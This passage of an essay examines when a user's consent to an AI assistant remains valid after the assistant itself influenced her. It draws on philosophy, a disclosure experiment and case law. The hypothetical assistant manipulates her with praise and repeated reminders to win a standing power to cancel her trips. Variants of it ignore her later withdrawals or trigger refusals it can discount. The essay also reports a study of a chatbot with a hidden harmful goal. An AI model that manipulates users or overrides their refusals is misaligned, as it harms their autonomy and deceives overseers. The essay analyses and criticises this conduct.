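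Enoch's account also suggests a better baseline. He says the woman is committed to going hungry only because she has been a victim of injustice. This is also a counterfactual claim, but it compares her with a version of herself whom nobody has wronged, rather than one whom nobody has influenced. If nobody had wronged her, she would probably want her full share of food, so the agreement would count.

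But if the assistant had used unjust means, her new preference would not be fully autonomous either, even though it was better for her. It is also hard to say what someone raised in a just society would want beyond obvious things like enough to eat.

### The colour of a shirt

Pruss (2025), in *Sensory-based hacking and consent*, raises a related problem about trivial influences. Suppose human beings are deterministic, so earlier causes fix everything they do. Someone offers you a business deal. You will accept if he wears a shirt of a certain colour and refuse otherwise, because the colour unconsciously reminds you of an excellent partner who has died.

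The shirt would have had the same effect on you whether he chose it to influence you or wore it by chance, though choosing it deliberately may make your consent seem invalid. Hunger and unconscious prejudice can also change people's decisions without giving them a reason. If such influences invalidate consent, much ordinary consent is in doubt.

Pruss tentatively suggests that the shirt may not matter if you had good enough reasons to accept anyway, but that it may undermine your consent if accepting was neither rational nor irrational. He thinks it is even more plausible that the shirt undermines consent when accepting was irrational, although irrationality alone doesn't make consent invalid. For example, a patient can validly agree to very painful surgery that will give her one more day of life.

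The discounting rule avoids some of this problem because it removes only the system's influence and leaves the woman's lunch and the weather in the baseline. But the assistant also has a voice and a screen with a coloured button, and these could decide the answer of someone who was nearly undecided. A strict rule would discount an agreement whenever a different button colour would have changed the answer, and no colour is neutral. It is more sensible to ask how much the button changes her chance of agreeing, since a change from 60% to 61% is hardly a reason to reject her consent.

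### Deliberate influence on a crowded train

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who pushes a rival off a crowded subway train to make him late for an interview. Some jostling is unavoidable on a crowded train, but that doesn't excuse the push. Likewise, unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate manipulation, which answers part of the objection. The same distinction applies to the shirt. It affects you the same way whether or not the man wearing it chose it deliberately, but you can complain that he exploited you only if he did.

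The subway case also suggests how to choose a baseline. We know the push made the rival late because we can imagine the same crowded train without it. Other passengers would still have bumped into him, but he would have reached his interview. We don't have to imagine an empty train. Similarly, the woman's baseline can include her upbringing, the advertising she has seen and her friends' opinions, and leave out only the assistant's praise and repeated reminders. This works after a month of conversation, but after twelve years it may be impossible to separate the assistant's influence from everything else in her life.

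### Comparisons without a neutral starting point

A comparison group can show how much an AI system affected consent even if the people in it didn't give their "true" answers. Suppose researchers randomly give people one of two assistants, which ask for permission in the same words and differ only in whether they keep bringing up past regrets. If the assistant that brings up regrets gets 100 more agreements per 1,000 people, upbringing and advertising can't explain the difference, because they influenced both groups.

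The result might still depend on the background. With different wording, or in a society where everyone already had an assistant, repeating the regrets might add only 20 agreements. The experiment also doesn't show whether repeating them was wrong.

A limit on how much a system may change people, such as Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence, doesn't require a neutral baseline either. A developer could compare the woman's answer with the one she gave a week earlier. But a weekly limit would allow slow pressure over many weeks, and it could forbid the assistant from telling her about a heart disorder if the news would change her mind in an afternoon.

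### Judging how the preference formed

Another reply is to judge how the preference formed. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Holt, who has never wanted children but agrees to have one because an unjust society punishes childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Raising the child takes constant attention, and Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure helped cause the preference behind it.

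He contrasts Holt with someone who gives away an ornament because her family used to punish her for wanting things for herself. Her generosity is now genuine, but it still seems wrong to take the ornament, because the threat of punishment left her little room to decide what to want. In another case, a patient chooses a dangerous operation because her society has taught her that only productive lives have value. She has room to think for herself, but no access to other ways of thinking. Holt, by contrast, got to know what raising a child was like and was left to form an opinion of it.

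By this standard, an assistant could reasonably suggest that the woman take an avalanche course and then leave her to think about it. Talking to her every evening about accidents and nothing else would be more like what the society did when it misled the patient. We can make this judgement without knowing what the woman would have said if nothing had influenced her.

But it may be hard to tell how a preference formed. Pettigrew notes that people sometimes come to prefer an option because they chose it, and Holt can't easily undo becoming a parent, so Holt's new outlook could be partly a rationalisation. AI systems are also good at directing people's attention, so we can't accept a change merely because attention produced it. Pettigrew's claim also covers only the second child, since Holt agreed to the first under pressure.

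The woman's own views about acceptable influence, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences", can help if she states them on the first day. Her upbringing shaped these views too, but the assistant had not yet influenced them.

The developer's motive can also matter. It is better to choose a phrase because it is clear than because it gets more people to agree. But the motive doesn't show whether the phrase changed anyone's answer.

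### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues try to avoid giving priority to any one version of the person. They point out that no real person could become the calm, impartial and fully informed version who might be given priority as an ideal. They propose a standard called unambiguous desirability, which a system's behaviour meets if every version of the person who could come about would find that behaviour at least as good as inaction.

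Each version is a cognitive state θ that has some chance of occurring under at least one policy. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward expected under policy π when version θ rates every step, including steps when the person is in a different state. The policy is unambiguously desirable if:

> EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

The inaction policy π₀ always meets the standard because it is as good as itself. A further objective, ParetoUD, therefore selects a qualifying policy that can't be made better for any version of the person without becoming worse for another.

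In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either, while the future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching. All three versions of Taylor think that staying undecided would be worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career. It gives the system no basis for choosing between them, so the system or its developer could end up choosing Taylor's career.

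This kind of agreement is often impossible. Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he rates inaction at a total of 50 over five steps and a single exposure at −60. Once he believes in them, he rates the same two policies at −500 and −300, so he prefers the exposure. Because the two versions of Bob disagree, the system must leave him alone. This is good for Bob, but it also means the personal trainer may never encourage the tired user to exercise.

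ParetoUD selects the default behaviour in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulate results. In the fifth, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. ParetoUD lets the system make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. Every version of Charlie accepts the result, but the system achieves it by frightening him, which would be an obvious concern under the bypassing test.

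Unambiguous desirability would rule out the month of pressure on the woman if the version of her who first refused would rather have had no assistant. But it could also rule out useful help. A highly persuasive system could turn her into many different versions of herself, and each has a veto, however unlikely that version is to come about. One might be so devoted to climbing that she would rather not know about her heart disorder, in which case the standard would forbid the assistant to tell the woman about it.

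The standard still needs an inaction baseline. After twelve years of dependence, an assistant that suddenly did nothing would leave the woman unable to manage her bookings and payments. Every version of her might prefer a somewhat manipulative assistant to that. A developer could therefore make the standard easier to meet by making users more dependent. Carroll and colleagues describe the baseline as the system not existing, but we can't say what her life would have been like if she had never had the assistant.

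They present unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's 2022 test of whether people think a nudge is beneficial both before and after it. Pettigrew's test is more practical for the woman because it needs only two versions of her, both of which actually exist. On the first day, she can say whether she would welcome a month of reminders, even if she refuses the permission. At the end, she can say whether she is glad she had them. Approval at both times would be good evidence that the reminders were acceptable, but she would still have to give the permission separately.

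### What remains of the objection

We don't have to accept every agreement just because no uninfluenced version of the woman exists. We can still ask whether a month of reminders changed her answer, and whether the assistant should have used them. But we shouldn't describe what we find as what she "really" wanted. It would be more accurate to say that people like her were less likely to agree when they received the same facts and request without the reminders.

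The objection is much harder to answer when people have used such systems for most of their lives, or when nearly everyone in their society uses them. Passing the counterfactual test is then weak evidence that an agreement is valid, because the baseline may already contain much of the same influence. Clearly failing it is more informative, because the assistant must have changed people's answers beyond the effect of the influence everyone shares.

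Some people may also be too undecided to have a stable answer to the request. For them, even a perfect experiment would only measure how different ways of asking affect how likely they are to agree. Whoever judges their consent then has to decide whether the system asked fairly.

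## Acting on an agreement that fails the test

The woman books another winter climb, and the assistant has to decide whether to cancel it. She has agreed to let the assistant do so, but nobody can show that she would have agreed without the month of praise and reminders. While that doubt lasts, the assistant should leave the booking alone, because without valid consent it has no more authority over her plans than it had on the first day. There are several ways to resolve the doubt, each with a drawback.

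### Voiding the permission or narrowing it

The simplest response is to void the agreement, treating it as if she had never given it. The assistant can comply at once by doing nothing. But she may lose a protection she wants and would have chosen on the facts alone. Voiding also does little to undo what the assistant has already done. If it has cancelled three trips, the developer can refund her deposits, but she will still have missed that winter's trips.

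It is less obvious how to give an agreement reduced weight, since the assistant either cancels a trip or doesn't. One way is to demand more certainty for more serious acts. Let p be the chance that her agreement is valid, and suppose that acting without valid consent is k times as bad as failing to act on consent that was valid. The expected cost of acting is k(1 − p), and the expected cost of holding back is p. Acting is therefore better only if:

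> p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 2, the assistant needs a chance of more than two in three, and if k is 9, it needs more than 90%. Holding a payment for a day, when she can release it with one tap, might have a k close to 1 and need only a little over 50%. A doubtful agreement might therefore justify a short delay but not a cancellation. The formula can guide action under doubt, but it can't create consent. If she never validly agreed, the assistant wrongs her by acting, even if the chance was high. Someone other than the developer should choose k.

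Another option is to rely on what she said before the assistant could influence her. She had refused, so the result is the same as voiding her later agreement. Earlier consent is more useful when people can anticipate the influence. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act would have allowed subliminal techniques for approved therapies if the people exposed to them gave specific informed consent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, urge caution about this exemption because the European Medicines Agency doesn't regulate digital therapies. Also, a patient who consents to a treatment that will change her outlook hasn't thereby consented to everything she may agree to afterward.

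### Asking again after disclosure

Asking the woman again leaves the decision with her. But a second yes means little if she still doesn't know what changed her mind, so someone should first tell her how the assistant influenced her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such disclosure protects people during a conversation.

They recruited 500 adults in the United States and analysed the results of 488, excluding the rest for reasons such as technical problems. Each participant chose a topic from a few on which their answers suggested they could be persuaded, then sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might steer them towards high-risk decisions. For 238 participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that it could be manipulative, and labels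 under its manipulative replies identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the goal it might serve. The other 250 used the same chatbot without the notice, labels or explanations.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chatbot tried to make them believe it. On average, their ratings rose 15.30 points without disclosures and 3.30 points with them, 78% less. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

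The disclosures lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but willingness to act on its advice by only 0.52. The smaller figure is more relevant to consent, because the woman is giving permission for an act. After the warning appeared, about 40% of messages from the disclosure group showed no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives.

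A developer would struggle to label the tactics in the woman's conversations as well as the experiment did. There, the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the labels came from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show whether such warnings make people reject good advice. This matters for the woman because some of what her assistant told her, including the accident figures, was true and important. A disclosure that made her distrust those figures would distort her judgment in a new way.

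The timing of disclosure may matter too. At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to achieve. People who had seen no disclosures during the conversation still rated its advice more favourably than people who had. This suggests that telling the woman everything after a month might do less than telling her as it happened, although the researchers didn't measure beliefs again at the end.

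A pause could let some of the influence fade, but a few days may not be enough, since part of a chatbot's effect on opinions can last for months. Each new request gives a wavering person another chance to say yes, so whoever asks the woman again should do so only once and accept a refusal as final for a fixed period.

### Undue influence and independent advice

English courts will set aside a contract or gift if someone obtained it by undue influence, which means misusing influence over the person who agreed. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts and later said their husbands had pressured or misled them.

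Normally, a person who complains of undue influence has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her affairs and that the deal calls for an explanation, the burden shifts to the other party to provide one. A child's birthday present to a parent needs no explanation, but the worse a deal is for her, the more convincing the explanation must be. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one side had influence over the other, but not that it misused that influence. A patient therefore doesn't need to prove that she trusted her doctor.

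An AI assistant is not on the traditional list, but the woman could easily show that she trusted hers, since it runs her calendar and payments. Unlike permission to renew a train ticket, an open-ended power to cancel her plans also calls for an explanation. By analogy, the developer would then have to explain her change of mind. Saying that the block was good for her would not be enough, because courts can set aside a deal even if it did the victim no harm.

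The baseline in these cases is a decision made of the person's own free will. Judges ask how she came to agree, so they don't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. But "free will" is vague. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, thought no more precise test was possible because people acquire and use influence in so many ways.

The House of Lords treats independent advice as evidence but not as a complete answer, because a person can fully understand a deal and still be under someone's influence. If the developer replies that the woman had such advice, it still matters whether the advice freed her from that influence. Lawyers for the wives argued that in practice the advice was often perfunctory and the whole system a charade. A solicitor who only explained what blocking involves would add little, because the woman already knew this. She would benefit more from discussing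 why she changed her mind with someone who had read the transcripts, without the assistant present.

Another English decision, the Court of Appeal's *UCB Corporate Services Ltd. v Williams* (2002), goes directly against the counterfactual test. Christine Williams had put up her home as security for her husband's family garage business. He let her believe that the business was only changing banks, when it was also borrowing much more. The trial judge found that her husband had used undue influence, but also that she would have signed if she had known everything and decided freely, so he ruled for the lender.

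The England and Wales Court of Appeal allowed the wife's appeal, even though it left in place the finding that she would have signed anyway. Her husband had deprived her of the chance to make a free and informed choice, and he could not escape the consequences by proving what she would have chosen. The lender could not rely on her signature either, because it had not checked that she received proper advice. Even with the agreement undone, the trial judge had to reconsider whether the lender could rely on an older claim against the house.

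This is the right result for the woman too. If the assistant's pressure produced her agreement, the developer shouldn't be able to defend it by predicting that she would have agreed on the facts alone. The counterfactual test is better used to detect that influence mattered than to excuse it. This objection doesn't apply if she had already decided to agree before the pressure began, because then the pressure didn't produce her agreement.

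### Entrapment and the date of the baseline

In US criminal law, entrapment is a defence for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime they weren't already disposed to commit. The Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) shows how long such influence can last. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered magazines containing photographs of nude boys when this was legal. After Congress banned receiving sexually explicit images of children by post, two government agencies set out to see whether he would break the new law.

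Over 26 months, government agents wrote to Jacobson as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Several letters defended sexual freedom and attacked censorship. The pen pal used "mirroring", reflecting Jacobson's own interests back at him, as a flattering chatbot might. When the two agencies finally sent him catalogues of illegal material, he ordered from both.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that he was disposed to commit the crime by the time he ordered. But the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was already disposed to commit it before agents first approached him. His earlier legal purchase showed only a general inclination. Similarly, a past remark by the woman that avalanches frightened her would be poor evidence that she was ready to hand over control of her bookings.

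Justice O'Connor, dissenting, thought the baseline should be when agents first suggested the crime. She pointed out that Jacobson ordered both times he had the chance, and that he could have thrown the earlier letters away. She warned that if the baseline were the first contact, every defendant would claim that something an agent said earlier had created the disposition. Someone who took a bribe, for example, might blame the agent's description of how much money was available.

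For the woman, the two dates are the same because the assistant asked for the permission before they had talked. If it had first asked at the end of the month, the new caution it had encouraged would count as her own disposition under O'Connor's date. First contact is therefore the safer baseline for a system that talks to someone every day, even if it makes some honest agreements harder to defend.

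The U.S. Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases* treats Jacobson's situation as unusual. Most people who accept an illegal offer can't use the entrapment defence, because a prompt acceptance is itself evidence that they were already willing. If the woman had promptly said yes on the first day, that would also have been good evidence that she was already willing.

### What the EU AI Act covers

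Article 5 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The main conditions, kept from the 2023 draft, are that the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, changes what they decide, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. This ban therefore still applies, despite news that the EU had delayed the Act. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026.

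The baseline is the decision the person would otherwise have made, but the clause doesn't specify whether she would have had a different assistant, a human adviser or neither. To fine a developer, an authority would ordinarily have to prove its case, including the harm.

Franklin and colleagues noted another problem with the draft, which focused on distorted behaviour rather than distorted preferences. If a system changed what someone wanted long before she acted on it, the link between the system's influence and her action would be hard to prove. They also proposed counting a decision as informed only if the person understands how the AI system influenced her. By that standard, the woman's decision was not informed, even though she knew exactly what blocking involved.

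These rules serve different purposes, and nobody designed them for a permission like hers. They would also treat it differently:

| Rule | Baseline | Who has to prove what | How her agreement would fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | A decision of her own free will | She shows trust and a deal that needs explaining, and the developer then explains it | Likely to fail without a good explanation |
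| Entrapment | Her disposition before first contact | The side that influenced her proves she was already willing | Fails, because she refused on the first day |
| EU AI Act | The decision she would otherwise have taken | The authority proves impairment, causation and harm | May be outside the ban if the harm is not significant |

The first approach suits consent best. Requiring every developer to prove that its users were already willing would be too strict, since people can legitimately change their minds. But requiring the woman to prove manipulation would be too lenient on the developer, which holds the records she would need.

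Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that stricter rules about consent typically fail to protect vulnerable people unless the surrounding conditions also change. They also consider abandoning consent in some areas. A developer could similarly decline to offer the standing permission, or change the conditions so that the assistant gains nothing from her answer.

### How a system could exploit the rule

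So far the assistant has been trying to get a yes. Suppose instead that its developer earns a commission on climbing trips, and that the woman sincerely wants the block after a frightening winter. The assistant could send her a lurid message about avalanches just before she answers. Her yes would look manipulated, and an assistant that applied the rule mechanically would ignore her answer and go on selling her trips.

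English law avoids this by allowing the victim of undue influence, but not the wrongdoer, to set the deal aside. Likewise, the woman or someone independent acting for her should be able to challenge her agreement, but the developer should not be able to use its own misconduct as an excuse. If there is real doubt, someone else should ask her promptly, because otherwise the assistant could end up treating her tainted agreement as a lasting refusal.

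A developer could also persuade the woman before the baseline date. It might give her a free weather app, fill it with accident reports for a year, and then sell her the assistant, which asks for the permission on what it calls the first day. Moving the baseline back to her first contact with any of the developer's products would prevent this, but then every old advertisement might count. This is a version of O'Connor's objection. A reasonable compromise is to count earlier contact only if it concerned the subject of the later request and came from the developer or someone working with it.

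The assistant might also leave the persuading to other people, for example by sending accident reports to the woman's mother, who then pleads with her. Similarly, in the wives' cases, the husbands applied the pressure and the banks wanted to rely on the resulting agreements. Courts had traditionally let a bank enforce the agreement unless it knew what the husband had done. The House of Lords instead expected a bank to take precautions whenever a wife offered to guarantee her husband's debts, however little it knew about the marriage.

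The bank had to take reasonable steps to make sure that someone had explained the risks to the wife. It didn't have to investigate the marriage, since Lord Nicholls thought an investigation would be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. A developer should take similar steps when it can see from the woman's messages that her family is pressing her to agree. If its assistant supplied the accident reports, the developer should be as responsible for the mother's pleading as if it had pleaded with the woman itself. But if the mother is simply worried, her worry should count as part of the baseline, like the rest of the woman's circumstances.

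### Whether to discount a refusal

An overprotective assistant could use the idea behind the rule to discount the woman's objections. Suppose she validly grants the permission in April and withdraws it in June, after a weekend with her climbing friends. The assistant might conclude that she would never have withdrawn it without them, ignore the withdrawal and keep cancelling her trips. It could dismiss every later objection in the same way and treat her anger as more evidence of her friends' influence.

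The discounting rule doesn't permit this, because it applies only to agreement. That limit is justified because wrongly discounting the woman's no means the assistant interferes with her life against her stated wishes, and she may have no way left to stop it. Wrongly discounting her yes leaves her in control of her plans, and she can still give the permission later.

Still, people can manipulate someone into a refusal as easily as into an agreement. A fraudster might spend weeks teaching a victim to distrust her bank, so that she refuses when it offers to hold a suspicious payment. Because her refusal is hardly free, the bank has good reason to ask her again, show her the evidence and involve someone she trusts. It may also have a legal power to delay the payment whatever she says. If so, it should rely openly on that power, which has its own limits, and not claim that she would have consented.

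Someone who can't understand the decision at all, such as a patient with delirium, may need others to decide for her. Her incapacity then justifies this, and someone independent should assess it. The assistant can't show that she lacks capacity by pointing out that her friends influenced her.

People can also arrange in advance for others to ignore their refusals, as Odysseus did. The woman might tell the assistant to hold any large payment she makes after midnight until morning, even if she objects at the time. The assistant would then be following an instruction she gave, so nobody would have to guess what she would have said. But the instruction should be specific and expire after a set time, and she should have a way to cancel it that the assistant doesn't control.

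For this purpose, a refusal is any answer that leaves the system without authority to act, whatever words the person uses. An assistant could ask, "Do you want me to stop protecting you?" and treat "no" as a refusal that nobody may question, but that answer is an agreement because it would let the assistant keep cancelling trips. Silence should also leave the system without authority to act.

The same protection should apply when the assistant itself caused the refusal. Suppose it persuades the woman not to let anyone read her transcripts. Her refusal still protects her privacy, so nobody may read them. But without them the developer would lack the evidence to defend her agreement, and the permission she gave in that agreement would lapse, so the assistant would gain nothing by keeping the transcripts hidden.

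### Who should judge the influence

The assistant should not decide whether its own influence was acceptable. If it wants the permission, it has a reason to choose a lenient baseline and describe its pressure as helpful advice. Even a confession is not always reliable, because an assistant that wants a refusal has a reason to find fault with itself.

An honest assistant could also make the same mistake twice. If it learned in training that praising the woman for staying at home is just kind, it will probably see nothing wrong with the praise when it reviews the month. A second copy of the same model would miss the problem too, and so might another model that the developer trained similarly.

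The labels in the disclosure experiment came from the chatbot's own plan, but the researchers had instructed it to choose its tactics explicitly, and it had no reason to hide them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that other systems could report on themselves. A system that learned to influence people through training on their approval might have no such plan to report. Developers should preserve complete records, including how often the assistant raised the subject, and let someone else interpret them.

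The reviewer should not work for the developer or have a stake in the woman's answer. The review would expose a month of private conversation, so it should happen only if she agrees, and she should be able to limit what the reviewer sees. Reviewing every small permission would be absurd. As in undue influence cases, it makes sense to require a review only when someone relies heavily on the system and the permission is serious enough to need explaining.

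### What to do about the woman's permission

The woman's permission meets both conditions. She relied on the assistant to manage her affairs, and it asked for an open-ended power that she had already refused once. The developer therefore has to explain her change of mind. It can show that the assistant gave her accurate figures, but it can't separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the evening reminders. By the earlier estimates, the chance that she would have agreed on the facts alone is at most 64%. If the threshold for a power to cancel trips is two in three, that is too low.

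The assistant should therefore not cancel the new booking. It can still warn her about a bad avalanche forecast, since it doesn't need permission to tell her the truth. It should stop bringing up her regrets and not discuss the permission for several weeks. If it has already cancelled any trips, the developer should compensate her, even if she now says she is glad, because her later approval doesn't make the cancellations permissible.

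After the pause, an independent adviser should go through the transcripts with her, if she agrees, and point out what the assistant repeated and what it left out. The adviser should also give her balanced facts about climbing and the restaurant. Then the adviser, not the assistant, should ask her once whether she wants the block. A sensible first offer would be a narrower version, such as a one-day hold on large payments that she can release herself.

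If she agrees, the permission should count. The month of conversation may still have influenced her, but she will have had a fair chance to reconsider. If she refuses, the assistant must accept that, even if it predicts that she will regret it. The delay also carries risk. During those weeks she might invest her savings in a failing restaurant, or be hurt on a climb that the assistant would have stopped if it had valid permission. The developer could have avoided much of that risk by leaving out the pressure.
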